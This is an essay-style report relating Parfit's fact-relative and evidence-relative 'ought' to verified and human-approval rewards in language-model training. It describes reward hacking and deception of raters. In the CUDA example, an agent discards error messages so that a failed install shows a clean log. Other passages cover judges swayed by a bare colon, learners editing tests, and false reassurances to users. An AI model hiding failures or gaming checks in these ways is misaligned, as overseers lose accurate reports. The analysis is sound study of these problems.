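# Verified rewards and human approval as fact-relative and evidence-relative training signals

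## Facts, evidence and two ways to reward a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces a written response to a written prompt. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a large amount of text, and then to give better responses. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a response, the response receives a score (the reward), and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

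For some tasks, a program can score a model's response by running code the model wrote or by checking its answer to a sum against the known answer. For other tasks, developers rely on people to read responses and judge which they prefer. In this report, a verified reward is one that comes from an automatic check or an observed outcome, and an approval reward is one that comes from a human rater's judgement or from a second model that predicts such judgements.

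Moral philosophers distinguish what someone ought to do in light of all the facts from what that person ought to do in light of the evidence. This distinction seems to fit the difference between verified rewards and approval rewards closely, but it is an open question how much of that difference it captures, and answering it requires a more exact account of both.

### Three senses of "wrong"

Derek Parfit set out the terms "fact-relative" and "evidence-relative" in *On What Matters* (2011). People often have to act without knowing all the relevant facts, and Parfit thought that in such cases the word "wrong" has several senses, which he defined using an "ordinary" sense. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine explains his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense assuming the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in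 the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense assuming the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense assuming the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and these beliefs were true.

In the essay's running example, a baby has a piece of candy that contains poison, and an adult nearby, who doesn't know this, kindly lets the baby enjoy it. This is wrong only in the fact-relative sense. If the candy is labelled "poisonous to infants" and the adult reads the label without drawing the obvious inference, leaving the candy is also wrong in the evidence-relative sense. It is still not wrong in the belief-relative sense, since the baby would be safe if the adult's beliefs were true. An adult who snatches away the unlabelled candy out of spite acts wrongly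 in the belief-relative and evidence-relative senses, but not in the fact-relative sense, because taking the candy saves the baby's life.

"Ought" divides in the same way. For Parfit, what someone ought to do in the fact-relative sense is what they have decisive reason to do, whether or not they are aware of the reason. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, quotes Parfit's case of a person who meets a poisonous snake and falsely believes that only running away will save them, when only standing still will. The person ought to run relative to their beliefs, but relative to the facts they have no reason to run and a decisive reason to stand still.

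The term "evidence-relative" is incomplete unless we say whose evidence is meant. The magazine essay distinguishes whether an act is wrong given the evidence available to the agent from whether it is wrong given what we know, even if the agent does not. In language model training, the learner (the model under training) and the human rater often have very different information, so a response can be reasonable on the learner's evidence and poor on the rater's, or the reverse.

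### The doctor and the three drugs

Frank Jackson's 1991 drug case best shows how far the standards can diverge. Kiesewetter (2011) reproduces it in full in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*. Jill, a physician, is choosing among three drugs for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve the condition without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely, and the other will kill the patient. Jill has studied the literature but has no way to tell which is which.

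Jackson's text has no numbers, but we can illustrate its structure by valuing relief at 80, a complete cure at 100, and death at −1000, and by treating A's relief as certain. Each possibility about B and C has a probability of one half on Jill's evidence.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Average on Jill's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Give B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
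| Give C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

Under the fact-relative standard, Jill ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure, because 100 is more than 80. Under the evidence-relative standard, applied to Jill's own evidence, she ought to give A. At these values, she would have to be more than 98 per cent sure which drug was the cure for giving it to have the higher expected value.

Jill's case differs from ordinary ignorance. In the snake case, a person tries to do what the facts require but gets the facts wrong. Jill makes no mistake, and she is right to prescribe A even though she knows for certain that it is not the best drug in the cabinet.

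As Jackson also pointed out, not every rule based on the evidence recommends A. A rule of choosing the drug most likely to be best would exclude A, which has no chance of being best, while B and C each have an even chance. The rule has to take into account how bad the bad outcomes are, as the averages in the table do. Parfit's definition also needs refining. All of Jill's beliefs are already true, so supposing them true changes nothing, and A remains the wrong drug by the facts. Kiesewetter makes this objection in a footnote that appears only in the preprint of the 2012 paper, using Parfit's own case about trapped miners, which has the same structure. To give the sensible verdict here, an evidence-relative standard has to judge acts by the risks that the evidence supports, not by whether they would be right in the fact-relative sense if a set of well-founded beliefs were true.

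### One "ought" or several

Jill has to write one prescription. Kiesewetter (2011) argues from this that a single "ought" must guide deliberation. Jill can consistently believe that she ought to give A relative to her evidence and ought not to give A relative to all the facts, but she cannot rationally intend both to give it and not to give it.

Philosophers who accept this disagree about which sense it is. Objectivists such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson hold that what one ought to do depends on the facts, whatever the agent knows. Perspectivists such as H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross hold that it depends on the agent's beliefs or evidence. *What kind of perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter, 2018) discusses an example of Thomson's in which Billy comes home at nine every evening and flips the switch in his hallway. One evening, through a series of coincidences that nobody could have predicted,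 flipping the switch releases a flash of electricity in the house next door and badly burns his neighbour Alice. Thomson accepts even here that Billy was morally obligated not to flip the switch.

Objectivists usually add that Billy is not to blame, and that Jill would be to blame for gambling on B or C, even though one of those is the drug she ought to give. Kiesewetter answers that this gives Jill no guidance when she decides, because she knows that A is not what she objectively ought to give. If she is rational and intends to do what she believes she ought to do, objectivism even leads her away from A and towards gambling on B or C. Fox argues more generally that if "ought" depended on all the facts, no moral theory could ever correctly guide anyone's action. Since theories sometimes can, Fox concludes that objectivism is false.

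Others accept several senses. Parfit thought that people who use only some of them will miss important truths and may disagree needlessly. Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, argue that "ought" always tacitly refers to some body of information, which the context supplies. This could be, for example, the agent's evidence or the set of all truths, which yields the fact-relative sense.

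Much of the case for this view comes from how people give advice. Suppose a colleague who knows that C is the cure walks in while Jill is reaching for A. The colleague will rightly tell her to give C, although A was the right choice on the evidence Jill had until then. An adviser doesn't have to know everything, either. In a case that Björnsson and Finlay borrow from Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, floodwater is rising, and the person in charge doesn't know which shaft they are in. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. On that person's evidence, blocking either shaft saves five on average, so leaving both open is the best choice.

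An adviser arrives with better but still partial information. The barrier at A will not hold, so trying to block A will partly flood both shafts and kill one miner, wherever the miners are. Leaving both shafts open will save everyone if they are in A and drown everyone if they are in B. On the adviser's evidence, trying to block A now saves nine, while each alternative saves five on average. The adviser therefore recommends blocking A. Neither the adviser nor the person being advised has said what is best given all the facts, because neither knows.

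Both camps can explain why the adviser is right. For Kiesewetter, the relevant evidence is what the agent will have when acting, which includes what the adviser has said. For Björnsson and Finlay, the person in charge wants the best available information because she cares about the miners' lives, so advice can help even if she and the adviser do not use "ought" in exactly the same sense. Either way, someone who knows more can rightly recommend an act that the agent's own evidence did not support. A reward in training is more like the adviser's verdict than Jill's deliberation, because it comes from outside the learner and can be based on information that the learner never had.

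### Reactions that occur and reactions that fit

Approval is a reaction, and people can react to something in a way it doesn't merit. Philosophers call a reaction "fitting" when its object merits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives the example that being lovable means meriting love, not just being someone whom people do or could love. Similarly, people can laugh at a joke that doesn't merit it, or fail to laugh at one that does.

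Suppose that someone points an unloaded pistol at a friend as a prank, and the friend is visibly frightened. Whether the fear is fitting is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether we judge it by the facts or by the friend's evidence. The fear does not fit the facts, because the pistol was unloaded and there was no danger. But it was entirely reasonable given the friend's evidence, which included every sign of danger.

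Many philosophers call an attitude "fitting" when it matches the facts and "warranted" when the person's evidence supports it. In *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, Blatter (2025) gives the example of someone who, through no fault of their own, falsely believes they have won the lottery. Their joy is warranted but not fitting, because they have won nothing. Blatter also argues that the usual account of how the two relate needs revision, since fear can be reasonable about something already settled, such as whether one's savings vanished in this morning's crash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the appropriate standard varies with the quality being judged. A person can be blameworthy without anyone knowing it, while a claim's credibility seems to depend on the evidence available to the person assessing it.

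Whether a rater approved of a response is a separate question from whether the response merited approval, judged by the facts or by the rater's evidence. A tired or hurried rater may approve of an answer that merits approval by neither standard.

### How reinforcement learning works

Training proceeds in rounds, often with the same prompts. In each round, the software gives the learner a prompt, the learner produces a response, and some procedure gives the response a numerical score. An update then slightly changes the learner's parameters, the many numerical settings that determine its output, so that responses like the high-scoring ones become slightly more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones slightly less.

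What changes over these rounds is the learner's policy, its disposition to give one response rather than another. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the policy as π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x, and the reward as r(x, y). In the simplest version, which treats each prompt separately, the aim of training is to find the policy π that maximises

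E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from π(y | x).

The E stands for the expected value, that is, the average reward over the prompts and over the responses that the policy would give to them. Take a single prompt for which a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If the learner answers correctly three times in ten, its average reward is 0.3, and an update that raises this to four times in ten raises the average to 0.4. (Because the quantity is an average, Jackson's drug case has a direct counterpart in training.)

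The reward is a number with no reasons attached, so the update strengthens a wrong answer that earns a 1 exactly as it would strengthen a right one. The result of training therefore depends on how well the reward tracks the intended standard, which is what the designers want, such as actual correctness or actual benefit to the user.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its reward on people's preferences. Liu and colleagues describe the usual three-stage procedure in their survey. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses written by people. They then show human raters two or more of the model's responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, which is much easier than writing an ideal response. In one example from the survey, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another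 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the reader to check the latest sources, and the rater prefers the second, longer answer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, typically a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single score. In the last stage, the reward model scores the responses of the model being trained with reinforcement learning, so people don't have to read each one.

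In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 per cent. The reward model is trained to give scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged. The reward model is also only an estimate, and a language model trained to earn high scores may find responses that it rates too highly. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for moving far from the language model's behaviour before this stage. Liu and colleagues trace the common design of the reward model to Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and the three-stage procedure to Ouyang and colleagues, whose InstructGPT (2022) they count among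 the landmark models of the method.

### Learning from verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, keeps the same cycle but replaces the reward model with a check. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples. In the first, the learner is asked for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. It may reason in any way it likes but must put its final answer in a marked place. A short program extracts the answer and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. In the second, the learner writes a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the checking program runs it on a few inputs with known results (the tenth number, for instance, should be 55). The reward is 1 if every test passes, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. By contrast, a request to explain opportunity cost in economics has no single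 correct answer. Scoring a response means judging its clarity and completeness, so developers use learned preferences.

Lambert was on the team that coined the name in a 2024 report on Tülu 3, a family of open models. The team nearly called the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but the name they chose covers more, because an answer can be checked even when there is no single true one, as when many programs pass the same tests. Learning from whether an answer is correct is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and in 2022 and 2023 projects such as STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", had already used known answers to train language models to reason in writing. Lambert says Tülu 3 added a simple recipe that preserved the model's general abilities. He describes OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek R1, models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, as the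 first successes of this kind of training, and says the rest of the industry soon made it a priority. Developers of reasoning models still use a great deal of RLHF as well, so one model may learn from both kinds of reward.

### A proposed pairing

Whether the primes below 20 add up to 77, or a program returns 55, does not depend on what anybody thinks, but a rater's preference depends on what the rater can see and understand of a response. This resemblance to the philosophers' distinction suggests the hypothesis that verified rewards train the learner to meet a fact-relative standard, while approval rewards train it to meet a standard relative to the rater's evidence.

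Suppose two programs look equally good on the page, but one contains a fault that no rater would spot by reading. If the hypothesis is right, the programs should get different verified rewards but the same approval rewards. Telling the rater about the fault should then lower the faulty program's approval reward, although the program hasn't changed, and leave the verified rewards as they were. Both parts of the hypothesis are open to doubt before any experiment, because a check covers only what its author thought to test, and a rater can approve of a response even when the rater's own evidence counts against it.

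## What a passed check and a rater's approval each report

We can test the pairing by asking what had to be true for the learner to receive each kind of reward.

### Four kinds of check

A verified reward of 1 always establishes that some proposition is true, though that proposition is often narrower than the one the designers care about. Someone also has to decide to use this proposition as a proxy for the intended standard.

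| Check | What a reward of 1 settles | Who ties it to the intended standard |
|---|---|---|
| Matched answer | The answer in the response equals the stored answer under the checker's rule | The authors of the answer key and of the matching rule |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected result on each listed input | The author of the tests |
| Formal proof check | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whoever translated the problem into formal language |
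| Observed outcome | The record showed the specified result in the specified period | Whoever chose the measure and the period |

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in verified rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish the reward the designer intends from the reward the checker gives. The intended reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct, which they describe as already a choice. If the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps shouldn't earn it. For example, a learner adding the primes below 20 could wrongly include 1, make an addition error that cancels the mistake, and receive full reward for answering 77.

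Matching an answer also requires a rule for when two answers are the same. "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares characters will treat them as different. The problem grows with the complexity of the answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected problems whose answers include equations, sets and matrices. They gathered 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, disagreed about whether an answer matched the stored one. Human judgements of equivalence agreed with o3 in 94 per cent of them. Whether two expressions denote the same matrix is a matter of fact, but in these cases a model's judgement was a better guide to that fact than the rule-based check.

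A response's match with the answer key can be accurate and still show less than the designers wanted. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions in mathematics and engineering, so models had to produce the answers themselves. The score of o3 fell from 69.1 to 62.9 per cent, and that of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 69.3 to 55.6 per cent. Some drop was likely because the task is harder without options. But in one problem they examined closely, the Qwen model had used the options to work backwards to the answer, and it made false assumptions without them. Picking the right option is a fact about the response, and whoever chose the multiple-choice format decided to treat it as a measure of the ability to derive the answer.

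The Fibonacci example in Lambert's textbook shows the same thing for test suites. Its three tests require the function to return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The sample solution passes all three by calling itself twice for every input above 1. This takes 177 calls for input 10 but more than 10²¹ for input 100, which would not finish in anyone's lifetime. The slowness hardly matters in a classroom exercise, but it would be a serious fault in a software library. A program that only stored the answers 0, 1 and 55 would also pass.

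*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal to ground rewards in the results of an AI system's actions, illustrates observed outcomes with a health agent that observes whether a user's sleep improved. If a wristband logs more hours of sleep this month than last, the log doesn't establish whether the agent's advice made the difference (the user may have been on holiday), whether the sleep was better as well as longer, or whether the improvement will last. One advantage of an observed outcome over a matched answer is that nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand.

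### What a proof checker certifies

Formal proof is the most favourable case for the view that verified rewards are fact-relative. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a mathematical statement and its proof, and a program called the kernel checks that each step is valid. Authors usually build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. They traced the path from an informal problem to a formal statement, a proof, the kernel's verdict and finally a reported score. The kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the formal statement matches the informal problem.

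The mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), illustrates the gap with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. A learner that had to prove it could never earn the reward, even with a flawless proof of the real theorem. That proof would be a rejected success, a response that meets the intended standard but doesn't get the reward.

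Other mistranslations make a problem too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an earlier version of the CombiBench collection, where the formal problem contained a condition that nothing could satisfy. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a trivial proof was enough. Rewarding that proof would be an accepted error, since it doesn't meet the intended standard.

Sometimes the informal problem is already wrong, and a better Lean translation can't fix it. One problem in the ProverBench collection concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It defines u as y − 2x and gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The problem's author had swapped x and u.

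The verification of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how people and programs divide the work. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

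A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it on four criteria. Programs could check three of them. The code compiled without errors on dozens of people's machines. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The fourth criterion was that Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory carefully vetted. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, divides his check similarly. He ran all 175,187 files through the kernel and links to a page explaining why the formal theorems correctly state the hypotheses.

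The vetting matters because a small mistake could have made the formal statement false. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Lean's version returns a placeholder there of about −0.98. Loeffler and Stoll, who wrote Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that the statement as first announced would have been trivially false if the placeholder had happened to be 0. The number 1 would then have counted as a zero with the wrong real part. They warn that an AI system could exploit such oversights.

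The amount people have to read varies widely. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a proof of a result about Fourier series. The project puts everything needed to state its main theorems in one file, so a reader can audit 170 lines on top of Mathlib, less than a hundredth of the project. According to Xena, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

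The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, such as a garbled definition that removes a group from the list, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem easier to prove.

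The kernel is also software and can contain bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have been very effective at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy human supervision. That proof assumes the underlying set theory is consistent, and it rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the compiler that builds it. Running a proof through several kernels gives us more confidence that the formal statement is true, but not that it means what its authors intended.

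### Fact-relative about a narrow proposition

Whether an act is right in Parfit's fact-relative sense depends on all the morally relevant facts, and a check covers very few of them. The three Fibonacci tests establish how a program behaves on three of its infinitely many possible inputs. For the designers, these results are only evidence about how it behaves on the rest. A valid proof is better in this respect because it covers every case within the formal statement, but it doesn't close the gap between that statement and the intention behind it.

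Treating the test results as evidence doesn't seem to make verified rewards evidence-relative. Anyone who had both the test results and the code for the program that only stores 0, 1 and 55 would have overwhelming evidence that it can't compute Fibonacci numbers, but the program would still earn full reward. Its reward depends on three facts about its output, not on what anyone's total evidence supports.

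The experts' role in formal proof doesn't make that reward evidence-relative either. If they had misread Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, the kernel would still have accepted only proofs of the statement as written. People choose the proposition, and the facts then determine whether a response satisfies it. A verified reward is therefore fact-relative only about the proposition that the check settles, and its value as a guide to anything else depends on how well people chose that proposition.

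### From two responses to a score

An approval reward usually starts with two responses to the same prompt. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a case in which an AI agent must install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log of the session. In one run, the CUDA installation fails and the log shows the error. In the other, it also fails, but the agent used a command that discards error messages, so the log is clean. To the rater, a clean log could also mean that the agent never tried to install CUDA.

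Suppose that not attempting the installation is worth 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −8. Suppose also that the rater has records showing that six in ten clean logs hid a failure, but is in a hurry and assumes the figure is one in ten without checking the records.

Lang and colleagues model the rater's choice with the formula

P(first over second) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂))),

where V₁ and V₂ are the values that the rater expects the two runs to have, and β measures how reliably the rater picks the run that seems better. With β = 1, the clean log's chance of beating the visible failure depends heavily on whose information we use.

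| Basis for the comparison | Chance that the clean log hides a failure | Expected value of the clean-log run | Chance of choosing it over the visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 100% | −8 | 2% |
| The rater's evidence | 60% | −4.8 | 31% |
| The rater's belief | 10% | −0.8 | 96% |

The rater's actual choices follow the last row. Developers then fit a reward model to many such choices using the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula introduced earlier. It has the same form as the formula above but uses the reward model's scores instead of the rater's expected values. If 75 out of 100 raters prefer A to B, the odds are three to one, and the best-fitting difference between the scores of A and B is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If raters also prefer B to C by three to one, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C by nine to one, whether or not they actually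 would.

The difference in scores does not show why the raters chose as they did. A 75–25 split produces a difference of 1.1 whether it comes from 100 people who all lean slightly towards A, or from 75 who like A and 25 who have noticed a serious fault in it.

The reward model also has less information than the rater. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the underlying language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numerical features, and in the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of these. Anything else the rater knew or looked up can affect the score only through the rater's choices. In the CUDA example, enough choices like the hurried rater's would train the reward model to score the clean log 3.2 points above the visible failure. This gap predicts raters' choices, and the reward model would apply it to new clean logs that no rater had read.

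Finally, training shifts the learner towards high-scoring responses, subject to the penalty for moving far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues call the penalty's weight τ. The best policy then multiplies the starting odds between two responses by e^(d/τ), where d is the difference in their scores. With d = 3.2 and τ = 1, the multiplier is about 25, so a response that was one-ninth as likely as its rival becomes nearly three times as likely. Halving τ makes it about 67 times as likely.

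### Raters who fall short of their evidence

The link between approval and the rater's evidence fails in the CUDA example. The rater's evidence favoured the visible failure, but the rater rewarded the clean log, like the adult who reads "poisonous to infants" and doesn't draw the obvious inference. Choosing the clean log made sense relative to the rater's beliefs, but not relative to the available evidence.

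In Lang and colleagues' model, the rater's belief can be any probability distribution over what might have happened, and the results hold whether or not the rater reached it by sound reasoning from the evidence. Approval in the model is therefore belief-relative, and it is evidence-relative only when the rater believes what the evidence supports.

Raters can also be too suspicious. In another example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation logs nothing by default. If the rater is too quick to suspect that an empty log means the agent skipped the task, the agent learns to print a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

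Real raters are likely to do worse than the model suggests. The model assumes that the better raters believe an option is compared with the alternative, the more likely they are to choose it. Lang and colleagues call this assumption false but optimistic, and they cite experiments in which deceptive behaviour emerged when human evaluators had limited time.

Lang and colleagues prove that if developers know exactly what a rater believed on seeing each log, they can sometimes work out the rater's values from the rater's choices. The choices contain enough information to do this in the NumPy case but not in the CUDA case, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. There, the choices reveal only an average of the values the rater places on those two outcomes, and no amount of data can separate them. In four small simulations with an artificial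 rater, taking the rater's beliefs into account led to the best policy in three cases where the ordinary method had failed, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. With human raters, developers would first have to find out what each one believes.

### Evidence that the learner writes

Jill's evidence about the three drugs came from a separate source, the medical literature. A rater's evidence about a chatbot's answer is largely the answer itself, including its explanations, its tone and any sources it cites. The chatbot produces both the answer and most of the evidence used to judge it, and training changes both.

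People sometimes have to judge on evidence from an interested party. Someone buying a used car should discount what the seller says, and an evidence-relative standard can allow for this. In principle, a rater could do the same. Lang and colleagues consider a rater who knows the learner's exact policy and reasons perfectly about probabilities. Even if this rater observed nothing, their feedback would match the policy's true value on average, because they could work out how well the policy performs. In this ideal case, a standard relative to the rater's evidence would favour the same policies as a fact-relative one.

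Lang and colleagues call the case unrealistic, and training makes it hard to approach. In the clean-log example, if the rater is careful and one clean log in ten hid a failure when the developers collected their comparisons, the rater's belief is exactly what the evidence supports. The reward model learns to value a clean log at −0.8 and a visible failure at −4. Training then favours suppressing error messages, which carries no penalty when the installation succeeds. Nine in ten clean logs may soon hide a failure, which lowers their average value to −7.2, but the reward model still scores them at −0.8. The rater made no mistake, but the learner's behaviour changed what a clean log was evidence of.

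Collecting new comparisons helps only if someone finds out what actually happened in some of the cases with clean logs, for instance by inspecting the machines or waiting to see whether the software works. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones based on the log.

Their model also leaves out the difficulty that an AI system can mislead the rater directly through what it says, because it assumes that what the rater observes depends only on the state of the world. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. Chatbots are often in a position to do this, since a user who asks for a summary of a long report may have only the summary to go on.

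### The case for the simple pairing

A defender of the original pairing could answer these objections by distinguishing a standard from its application. The standard of proof in a criminal trial is relative to the evidence, even though juries sometimes misjudge the evidence. Approval might be evidence-relative in the same way. Developers also fit reward models to the choices of many raters, so raters' errors may cancel out, and the fitted score may be closer to what the evidence supports than any single verdict is.

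Averaging raters' choices helps when they make different mistakes, but not when they share one. If 100 raters all assume that one clean log in ten hides a failure, averaging their choices gives the same wrong score with less noise. The reward model will learn the shared mistake as readily as a sound judgement, and training will push the learner towards responses that benefit from it.

I find a different defence more convincing, one based on when people exercise their judgement.

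A check relies on judgments people made before the response existed, when they wrote the answer key, the tests or the formal statement, so the response can't influence those judgments. Raters make their judgments after reading the response. For example, adding a confident explanation to a faulty program without changing how it runs won't change its test results, but may raise its approval.

This contrast holds under all three amendments. A check may settle few facts, but a persuasive explanation doesn't change them. Raters may misread their evidence, and the learner may have written most of it, but their approval still depends on what they see. The simple pairing of checks with facts and approval with evidence is therefore a useful first guide to which responses training will strengthen.

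The contrast between a passed check and a rater's approval holds only while the response cannot influence the check. A learner that can edit the tests can change what they test. Language models that act as judges are harder to classify. Gupta and Joshi count a judge as a verifier when it compares a response with a reference answer, and a judge that decides whether two matrices are equal is estimating a fact. But the wording of a response can sway such a judge much as it can sway a human rater. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges can be led to approve a response that contains only a colon.

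## What rewards for outcomes teach a learner that cannot foresee them

A verified reward depends on facts about each case, some of which the learner cannot know when it responds. If a hospital paid Jill, the physician in Jackson's drug case, by her patients' results, her pay would depend on whether drug B or drug C was the cure, which she could not know when she prescribed. Training on such rewards teaches, on average, the response that is best given the learner's evidence.

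### Averaging over cases that look alike

Take all the training cases in which the learner sees the same prompt x. They may differ in facts that the prompt doesn't reveal, such as which drug is the cure. Call these hidden facts w, and let r(w, y) be the reward for response y when they hold. The learner sees only x, so its policy π(y | x) is the same in all these cases, and its average reward on them is

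Σ_y π(y | x) · Q(x, y), where Q(x, y) = Σ_w P(w | x) · r(w, y).

Here P(w | x) is the share of cases with prompt x in which w holds, so Q(x, y) is the average reward for giving y whenever x appears. Because the probabilities π(y | x) add up to 1, the first sum is a weighted average of the Q values. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the learner earns the most reward by always giving the response with the highest Q.

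This is the same calculation as in the last column of the drug-case table, which weights each possible outcome by its probability on the evidence. The reward in each case is fact-relative about the proposition the check settles, but the policy that earns the most reward is evidence-relative. The learner's evidence is the prompt and whatever past cases have shown about prompts like it.

Training does not require anyone to calculate Q. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes the standard family of update rules, which compare the reward a response earned with a baseline, such as the learner's average reward on that prompt. Hidden facts may push a single update in the wrong direction, but over many cases the updates make responses with above-average expected reward more probable and the others less probable.

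Kiesewetter objected that a fact-relative "ought" gives Jill no guidance, and Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, sets out the same objection to fact-relative norms in general. A fact-relative reward avoids this problem because the training software applies the norm once the result is known, so the learner never has to apply it.

The argument also applies to questions with fixed answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model's answer either matches the key or doesn't. A predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which. Two sums can look alike to such a learner, in the relevant sense, if it can't tell that its method works on one and fails on the other.

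### Training on the drug case

Suppose a learner prescribes for thousands of patients in Jill's situation. B is the cure for half of them and C for the other half, and nothing in the records shows which. As before, the reward is 80 for relief, 100 for a complete cure and −1000 for death. A learner that starts by choosing at random averages about −273. The table compares each response with that baseline.

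| Response | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | +353 | +353 | +353 |
| Give B | +373 | −727 | −177 |
| Give C | −727 | +373 | −177 |

Whenever B is the cure, the update favours B slightly more than A. But when C is the cure, it favours A over B by much more, so over both kinds of case the learner becomes more likely to give A and less likely to give B. As it gives A more often, its average reward rises towards 80, and B and C, which still average −450, fall further below that average. The learner settles on A, although A isn't the best drug for any of its patients.

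Suppose the patient's record also contains a cue, such as an enzyme level, that points to the cure with reliability p. Following the cue earns 100p − 1000(1 − p) on average, or 1100p − 1000. This is more than the 80 earned by giving A if p exceeds 1080/1100, or about 0.982. If the cue is right 97 per cent of the time, following it would earn 67, so the learner should ignore it and keep giving A. If the cue is right 99 per cent of the time, following it would earn 89, and training would teach the learner to do so.

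The outcome reward would teach the learner to follow the cue even if no rater knew that the cue existed. A rater who reads the same record without seeing the significance of the enzyme level will think that the learner is gambling with the patient's life, and will prefer A every time. An approval reward from this rater would therefore teach the learner to give A. Both policies are sensible on somebody's evidence, but the outcome reward lets the learner use evidence that the rater lacks or doesn't understand.

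Whether the learner ought to follow the cue also depends on the reward values. If the cue is 99 per cent reliable, following it completely cures 990 of every 1,000 patients and kills ten. Few doctors would accept ten deaths to improve on partial relief from a minor skin complaint. If the reward for a death were −100,000, the cue would have to be right more than 99.98 per cent of the time to be worth following. Training finds the best policy for the reward values it is given, even if the designer has set them badly.

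### Enough cases, new cases and the right update

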